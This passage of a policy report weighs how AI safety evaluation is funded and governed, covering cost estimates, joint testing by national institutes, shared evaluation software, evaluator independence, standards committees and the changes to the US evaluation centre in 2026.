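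The study also leaves out participants' labour, on the grounds that they would have been doing research anyway. It counts only about $1 million for conference fees and travel, or roughly 550 attendances at the 2009 cost of $1,757 each. If each attendance required three months of extra work, participants would have spent another $20 million at the study's own labour cost of about $146,000 a year, and the lower ratio would be about 2. On the other hand, neither ratio includes the time that better search engines saved the public. The study is therefore good evidence that TREC's benefits exceeded its costs, but weak evidence of by how much.

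The ratios shouldn't be applied to AI safety. Most of TREC's measured benefit was research labour saved by companies and universities, whereas a safety evaluation is valuable mainly because of the harm it helps prevent, which a survey of researchers can't measure. TREC's participants also had reason to take part and discuss their failures, because doing so improved their products. A developer whose model fails a safety test may have to delay its release, so it has a reason to stay away.

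Even TREC had trouble keeping up with industry, and AI benchmarks go out of date much faster. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its document collections were too small compared with those of search companies.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme moves some of the cost of writing tests to outsiders, which could save NIST much of the expense of hiring expert question writers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, an organisation can submit its own dataset and tasks, and NIST will report how leading models perform on them. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety. This approach works best in fields where outside groups already want to know how good the models are. It is less suitable for weapons-related tests, because few organisations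 can write them and not all of those should circulate them.

### Joint testing by national institutes

The international network of AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises, in which members share the work instead of pooling money. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the US, though a member of the network, did not.

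Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those for cyberattacks. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The fraud and leaks tests had 158 tasks in nine languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests, while other members supplied native speakers to check translations and judge the agents' behaviour. Testing two agents on every task produces 316 transcripts per language. If each transcript takes ten minutes to read, an institute responsible for one language would need about 53 hours. An institute working alone would need about 474 hours for all nine languages, and readers of each.

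Coordination uses up some of the saving. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors. If each spent two weeks on the exercise, their time would be worth about $700,000 at the $125 an hour used in earlier examples. Some institutes also have to borrow staff. Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

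The results were also somewhat less useful to members, who agreed that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to assess particular models. The fraud and leaks results identify the models only by letter, so a minister who wanted to know whether a particular product was safe would still need a national test. In addition, 148 of the 158 tasks came from public datasets, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

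### Open-source tools

UK AISI pays for most of the development of Inspect, its evaluation software, and lets anyone use it for free. Outside researchers contribute benchmarks in return.

Shared software saves money because institutes don't have to solve the same engineering problems separately. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team built a shared system, it spent about $5,000 in staff time to prepare one benchmark. At that rate, ten institutes that each prepared the same 50 benchmarks would spend $2.5 million in total, against $250,000 if one did the work for all. The real saving would be smaller, since every institute has to learn the software and adapt it to its own computers.

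The UK controls the main version but must maintain it for users who pay nothing. A faulty scoring program in the shared software would give every institute the same wrong result, so institutes still need engineers who can check the code.

### Contracts and joint research

A public body that hires a contractor gains outside expertise but still pays for the work. In the EU's tender for AI safety work, the Commission pays, chooses which risks the work covers and decides what to do about the findings. Contracting saves money only if the contractor can do the work more cheaply than permanent staff.

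A joint research agreement shares the cost. It allows the US government to contribute staff and facilities but not to pay its partner. Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark under such an agreement, and the US centre chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the process in any field the government wanted, but that officials had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

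The centre got a benchmark it might have struggled to afford. But Scale is not a neutral partner, because it sells data and testing services to AI companies, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 per cent stake in it in 2025. These ties don't show that DualChem is biased, but a government that uses a test from such a company should have its own specialists check the questions and scoring before relying on the results.

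### The $10 million loan

Other parts of government can lend money or buy services. In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2024) announced $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund for the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Representative Haley Stevens described the money to FedScoop as a "one-time grant" and called for steady appropriations instead. IFP calls it a loan, which is closer to the fund's usual terms.

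MeriTalk reports that the GSA required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment from February 2024, and gave priority to full repayment from May 2025. The centre received its money between those dates, so it would owe at least $5 million unless it negotiated an exception. Congress earmarked up to $10 million for the centre in 2026, so the minimum repayment would equal half of that maximum.

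The fund's page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists the project's repayment status as 20 per cent, without a definition of the percentage. It could mean that NIST has repaid $2 million of the full $10 million, or $1 million if it owes only half. NIST had committed $6.2 million of the money to specific costs.

The loan gave no outside company any influence, but the centre can't pay permanent staff from money that runs out after two years. A second loan of the same size would be hard to get, because the House and Senate proposals for 2027 would each give the whole fund $5 million.

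IFP suggests that NIST could move money from its other research, the Commerce Department could use a reserve for one-off expenses, and other government agencies could buy evaluations from the centre. Selling evaluations to agencies would bring in money without involving developers, but the agencies that paid would decide what the centre tested. Agencies tend to need answers about tools they plan to use, which may leave little time for research on new risks.

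### A foundation for private gifts

The proposed *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), or EPIC Act, would create a non-profit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work, including developing benchmarks. The foundation could pay for fellowships, travel and housing for visiting researchers, and could transfer money to NIST. NIST could give the foundation $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, enough for two to five people at $250,000 each. Within a year, the foundation would have to produce a plan to become self-supporting in the next five years, so it would eventually depend on donors.

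As safeguards, the bill would require the foundation to publish each year the names of its donors and any restrictions they placed on their gifts. The foundation's rules would have to include "appropriate limits" on donors' ability to choose how it used the money. Commerce Department employees could not be voting members of its 11-member board, and board members and staff would have to stay out of decisions that affected their own or their relatives' finances.

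The bill would let AI developers donate and would not cap the size of a gift. Its conflict rules cover the personal interests of people who work for the foundation, but not the interests of its donors. If a developer paid for a large share of the foundation's AI work, the board might avoid a project that could embarrass that developer, even if no board member had a personal stake in the company. In a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats, one supporter says the foundation should add to public funding, not replace it, and that the board would have to prevent conflicts of interest.

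AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* lists no action on the House version after its introduction in April 2025. Like the bill to write the centre into law, it will lapse if it doesn't pass by January. The centre therefore can't plan on money from the foundation.

### Non-profit evaluators and free access

Donors already fund evaluators on a scale comparable to government funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. That is about seven times the US centre's 2026 earmark. METR says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. A government can read METR's published results for free but can't decide what METR tests.

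OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give METR free access to their models and the tokens to test them. They don't pay its salaries, so METR is financially independent of them in one sense, but it would need much more money if they withdrew the free access and tokens. Several of METR's staff used to work for those companies, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its links with people and investors connected to Anthropic.

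Government institutes have the same problem. If developers charged list prices, testing ten models a year at the larger token limits in the earlier example would cost $4.6 million, almost half of the US centre's $10 million. The centre also could not test an unreleased model if its developer refused to provide it, however much money the centre had.

### Embedded evaluators and paid audits

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can watch training and speak to staff, so they may find problems that tests of a finished model would miss.

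METR has placed six people at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legal advice or, usually, the design of the models. At the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a well-paid specialist, a team of six would cost $2.1 million a year. A team at each of the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September would cost $12.6 million, more than Congress earmarked for the entire US centre.

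Developers will pay for some of these teams. Anthropic is directly funding the consultancy Accenture's work, while non-profits in Anthropic's pilot projects would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet this condition, because it also has a joint business group with Anthropic.

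Illinois' SB 315 also makes developers pay for audits. A legal duty to pay is more dependable than a voluntary promise, and it costs taxpayers little beyond supervising the audit system. But if a developer also chooses its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it.

### Does dependence change the findings?

The argument that payment from developers weakens an evaluator's independence relies mostly on evidence from other industries. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite research on financial auditing, where auditors' financial ties to clients push findings in management's favour. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that an evaluator may also own shares in a developer or hope to work for it later.

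Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide experimental evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the fixed fee.

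In AI, the evidence shows that developers can limit what evaluators disclose, but not that they have changed a test result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that some existing contracts stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both companies had publicly promised editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

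Benchmark developers have faced similar pressure. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

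Bias would be harder to detect in AI evaluation than in a pollution audit, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Evaluators therefore must rely heavily on judgement, and even honest evaluators may unconsciously give a friendly company the benefit of the doubt.

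### Can rules protect independence?

Fixed fees would reduce evaluators' incentive to please a developer, especially if a public body collected the fees and assigned the evaluators. Industry has paid for shared inspection before, when more than 20 German entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865 (Koivula and Tlaie). If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the cost of a 30-person programme equally, each would pay $2.3 million to $2.9 million a year. No single company could then punish an unwelcome finding by cancelling a contract, though it could still refuse access to its model unless the law required it.

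Publication rights help with a different problem, which is that a company may keep an evaluator's honest conclusions private. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. These are strong terms, but Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. New evaluators, who most need to show that they are independent, therefore have the weakest protection.

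A public core team is the most important safeguard because it can check other people's work and doesn't depend on developers' money. To do this, it has to choose its own questions, keep some tests secret, repeat a sample of outside evaluations and publish its conclusions. Public employees can still have conflicts of interest, especially if they used to work for a developer or hope to, so they too need rules on shareholdings and future jobs.

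Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported in November 2026. He is right that a review of cyber or biological weapons risks may need classified information. But the government can give contractors clearances, and METR's fundraising suggests that some outside groups have more money for staff than the US centre does. His argument therefore better supports keeping classified tests under government control than having public employees do all the testing.

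Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release. Reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The three test suites in the earlier example take 535 staff hours per model, so finishing them in 30 days would need about three people working full time. Testing five models at once would need about 16 people, roughly the lower estimate for the US centre's entire staff.

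## Does a larger budget give a country more say over evaluation standards?

A larger budget helps a government build tests and tools that others use. It seems to matter less for access to models or for the text of formal standards, where a country can also gain influence by hosting AI companies or by being a market they want to sell to. The claim that money buys a say depends on five steps:

1. Money pays for skilled staff.
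2. Developers let those staff test their models.
3. The testing produces useful methods.
4. Other governments and developers adopt the methods.
5. Committees write the methods into standards.

The first step mostly holds, although hiring rules and a shortage of posts limit it in the US. The evidence for the later steps is mixed.

### Access to models

UK AISI tests leading models before their release and says it also has privileged access to how companies develop them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* examined the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable. Each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, the US centre. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

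This comparison covers only two documents, and the developers decided what to put in them. The US centre may have reported flaws privately, especially in classified work. But even if the UK institute finds more flaws, that shows only that a larger team can make better use of the access it gets.

The US centre gained access to unreleased models with a budget of about $10 million a year. Within a year of her appointment, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

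Jurisdiction is a likely reason. All five developers are American or American-owned, and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict their exports. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Companies have good reason to cooperate with a department that has this power, even if its testing unit is small.

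Market size may have a similar effect. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, as it was opening an office in Tokyo. A company that wants to sell to Japanese businesses and ministries benefits from a good relationship with the government, whatever the institute's budget.

Export control and market size don't fully explain the UK's influence, since it has no power over American exports and a much smaller market than the US. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and in 2023 the UK hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. The UK also offers companies skilled testers who find real flaws. A government without major developers or a large market probably has to rely mainly on such expertise, so its budget may matter more than the US centre's does.

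An institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, once the company had published the model's weights.

### Adoption by others

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, is the clearest case of a well-funded institute changing how others work. The institute released it for free in May 2024, and METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, have used it. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and in January 2025 the US institute published a version it had adapted to run in Inspect.

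A country could build software like Inspect on a much smaller budget than the UK's. Five engineers at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of UK AISI's funding. Canada, Singapore or Australia could afford that. The UK's money probably helped it hire good engineers early and keep them on the project, but Inspect also spread because it was free and available when other evaluators needed it.

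Inspect gives the UK only a limited say. People who use it accept its way of recording results and connecting models to tools, but they still choose the tasks, the scoring rules and what score should cause concern.

A country has more influence over evaluation standards when another country adopts its tests. In July 2026 the UK and US institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that used The Last Ones, a simulated company network designed by British staff, to measure the model's ability to attack a company. NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts within the standard limit of 100 million tokens, while the best closed models had succeeded in six or seven. NIST also noted that the simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms and that its designers deliberately included an attack route.

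But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the same assessment used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. AgentDojo came from researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Government evaluators evidently adopt useful tests from groups with far smaller budgets than a national institute's.

Singapore has also gained influence with a modest budget. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a set of tests and software for checking AI systems, and it later worked with NIST to map AI Verify's terms to those of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. It led the drafting of a 2024 guide to AI governance for Southeast Asian countries and ran part of the third joint testing exercise.

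Singapore is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks. It spends a lot on this work for its size, at least as a share of public spending. The comparison with NIST's framework also made Singapore's approach easier to use alongside the American one, which is different from persuading the US to change its own. Singapore's experience suggests that a small country can get a regular place in the discussion by starting early and organising work that others want to join, but it is less clear whether a small country can win an argument against a larger one.

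### The cost of sitting on committees

NIST has more than 400 technical staff on over 1,600 standards committees, which gives the US an unusually large presence. Recent spending on AI explains little of this, since NIST had already counted almost 400 staff in this kind of work in an older report. If each of the 400 spent 5 per cent of their time on committees, the total would be 20 FTE, or $5 million a year at $250,000 each. That is equal to half of the US centre's annual budget, though the committees mostly deal with subjects other than AI.

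Each participating country has one vote in ISO and IEC committees, whether it sends one expert or 20. CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that write most European standards, also take population into account in their final votes. A larger budget pays for time to write the first draft, comment on every later one and lead the working groups. Those who do this work have considerable influence, because other delegates usually amend an existing text instead of starting again.

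Few public figures exist for the cost of taking part, so the next table estimates it from assumptions. It covers an expert who spends a quarter of the working year on AI standards and attends two meetings abroad.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Working time | 500 hours at $125 | $62,500 |
| Travel | 2 meetings at $4,000 | $8,000 |
| **One expert** | | **$70,500** |
| **Four experts** | One for each of four working groups | **$282,000** |

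A four-person delegation would cost $846,000 over three years, slightly less than building the 200-task agent suite in the earlier example. The yearly cost is about 3 per cent of the US centre's $10 million and 4 to 6 per cent of the annual funding announced in Canada, Singapore and Australia. Some national standards bodies also charge experts a fee to take part. Any government that can afford an AI institute can afford a delegation, though a small institute may struggle to spare its best people.

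The cost is a bigger obstacle for charities and small companies. A consumer group with an annual budget of $500,000 would have to spend more than half of it on the same delegation. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the 143 members it examined on the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies, and only about 9 per cent from civil society. The EU tries to reduce the imbalance with grants for individual experts and funding for organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses.

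Money therefore seems to matter most until a country can send competent people to every important meeting. Beyond that, a government gains more from experts who stay for years and know the other delegates. Small countries can also take on important roles, as Denmark's standards body does by running the secretariat of the European AI committee.

Even a successful delegation may not get its tests into a standard, because test questions go out of date quickly. Sayash Kapoor, who led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He explained that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Committees can't standardise a way to judge every step until someone develops a reliable one, and a country that did so could have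 real influence.

### How far does money explain Europe's late standards?

In May 2023, the European Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until the end of April 2025 to write the standards that would support the AI Act. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they were working to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

The Commission's timetable was unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, while ISO says an international standard usually takes about three years. At the normal pace, the work would have finished around May 2026, so the schedule alone accounts for about 13 months of the delay. Drafting also began before the EU's legislators had agreed on the final text of the Act.

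The subject was also difficult. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally accepted can presume they meet the corresponding part of the law, so the text has to be precise enough to work almost as law. It also has to protect people's health, safety and rights. The committee couldn't simply copy existing international standards on AI management, because those were written largely from the point of view of the organisation using AI.

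Staffing explains some of the rest. Most committee members have other jobs, and their employers decide how much time they can give. If 120 experts each gave a tenth of their time, they would supply the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, but they would spend much of that time catching up on documents and meeting with one another. Twelve full-time drafters would cost about $3 million a year at $250,000 each and would probably make faster progress.

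CEN and CENELEC's October 2025 remedies for the delays suggest that procedure was at least as great a problem as money. The two organisations gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active on the committee, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if it had received enough support in an earlier one. Neither change required a large increase in funding.

A larger national budget might have let a country supply more of the drafters, but it would not have given that country control of the result, because its drafters would still have needed agreement from the others. The Commission has a stronger position because the AI Act lets it adopt its own technical requirements in some circumstances when suitable standards are missing. This power comes from law and the size of the European market, not from the EU's fairly small spending on testing.

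### What happened to the US centre in 2026

The US centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days. The White House had him removed after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over later that month.

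White House officials became involved in running the centre at about the same time. CNA later reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it.

In May the centre seemed to be gaining importance. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described its three new testing agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. But according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website that same month without explanation.

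On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a leading role in testing. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that defends critical infrastructure to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order.

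Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter to let the centre publish where possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also noted that the centre's earlier reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

During the pause, NIST still released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days later. Both models are Chinese, so the restriction may have applied mainly to American ones. If so, the public still got reports on models that anyone could download, but not the reports that depended on the centre's access agreements.

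The centre also had little influence on decisions that its tests could have informed. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government blocked the model, but the outcome depended more on a struggle among senior officials and business leaders, according to Transformer. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across government. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out the centre, NDTV reported.

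Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, three months after he started (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

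The centre moved closer to the White House in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre took its present name. In early October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to a report about a week later, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, according to CNA.

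In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could now affect judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy, and he worries that it draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

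No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a test result. But if the reports are accurate, the June instruction already kept some findings from the public, so the critics' concern is reasonable even if every result is correct.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The UK offers some support for this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, the institute lists backing from the Prime Minister's office among its resources, and it has far more money than the US centre. Like the US centre, it has an interim director, so neither political closeness nor temporary leadership has to prevent an institute from doing good work.

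The important difference is that UK AISI has continued to publish findings about American models. A closer relationship with the White House would probably increase the US centre's influence inside government, but it would do much less for the centre's influence on how others test AI if they couldn't see its methods or results. The relationship hasn't brought the centre more money so far either, since the President requested $27 million before the autumn changes and Congress has not approved it.

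A larger budget would not have prevented most of these events. With $84 million a year, the centre would have had more reports in June but would still have withheld them. Researchers outside NIST may also face limits on publishing. In its NIST budget submission for 2027, the agency says it will follow guidance that bars using federal funds to publish research results unless a law requires publication or an agency approves it in advance.

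Legal authority might help more than a larger budget. Transformer notes that developers and federal agencies have no legal duty to act on the centre's findings. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to sideline, and an early draft of the legislation would also have let it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. These changes would cost little compared with a large testing programme.

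### Why nobody has measured the effect of money

There are too few countries to separate the effect of budgets from everything else. The International Network has ten members, counting the EU, and only six have published figures that allow even a rough comparison. A correlation between budget and influence has to reach a certain size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

smallest convincing correlation = t ÷ √(t² + d)

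Here d is the number of countries minus two, and minus one more for each other factor in the analysis, and t is the usual 95 per cent threshold for that value of d. To be statistically significant, the correlation would have to be at least 0.63 with ten countries and 0.81 with six, where 1 is a perfect relationship. If the analysis of six countries also allowed for national wealth, legal powers and the presence of AI companies, the figure would rise to 0.997, which real data almost never reach.

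Those other factors tend to go together with larger budgets. The UK is rich, hosts a leading developer and funded its institute early. A poor country with a large testing budget and no AI companies would be a useful comparison, but none exists. Influence may also lead to larger budgets, because an institute that already has access and a good reputation can more easily persuade ministers to fund it. There is also no agreed way to measure influence. The US centre would look about as influential as UK AISI if measured by access agreements, but the UK would be far ahead if measured by outside users of each body's software.

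The events of 2026 come closest to testing this. The US centre's public influence fell even though its regular funding stayed at about $10 million and its home country and the companies it tested stayed the same. This is good evidence that leadership and permission to publish affect influence. Because the budget hardly changed, it can't show whether money does too.

The spread of Inspect shows that a government without the largest AI industry can still shape how others work. The US government puts more weight on market size. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, claims that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". That slogan isn't evidence, but if it is right, evaluators everywhere will mostly follow the leading companies. The leaders of those companies have already agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, under the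 White House accord they signed in September, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Several future events could help to separate these explanations.

| Event | If budgets matter most | If companies and markets matter most |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre gets $27 million but no new powers | More outsiders use its tests | Little changes |
| The UK cuts its institute's budget sharply | Developers and other institutes turn to it less | It keeps its access and users |
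| A well-funded institute in a small market asks to test unreleased models | Most developers agree | Most refuse or offer less |
| A large market with a small institute makes the same request | Most refuse or offer less | Most developers agree |

One such event would not settle the question, since a budget often changes at the same time as a government or a director. The second and third would be the most informative, because the US centre's position depends on many things besides its budget.

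Standards committees could provide better evidence sooner, because each draft receives hundreds of comments. Researchers could record which delegation proposed each change, how many paid hours it had and whether the committee accepted the change. Grants for experts would allow an even stronger test. If a scheme scores applicants and funds those above a cut-off, researchers could compare people just above and just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. If the funded experts got many more of their proposals into the final text, the money would be the likely reason.
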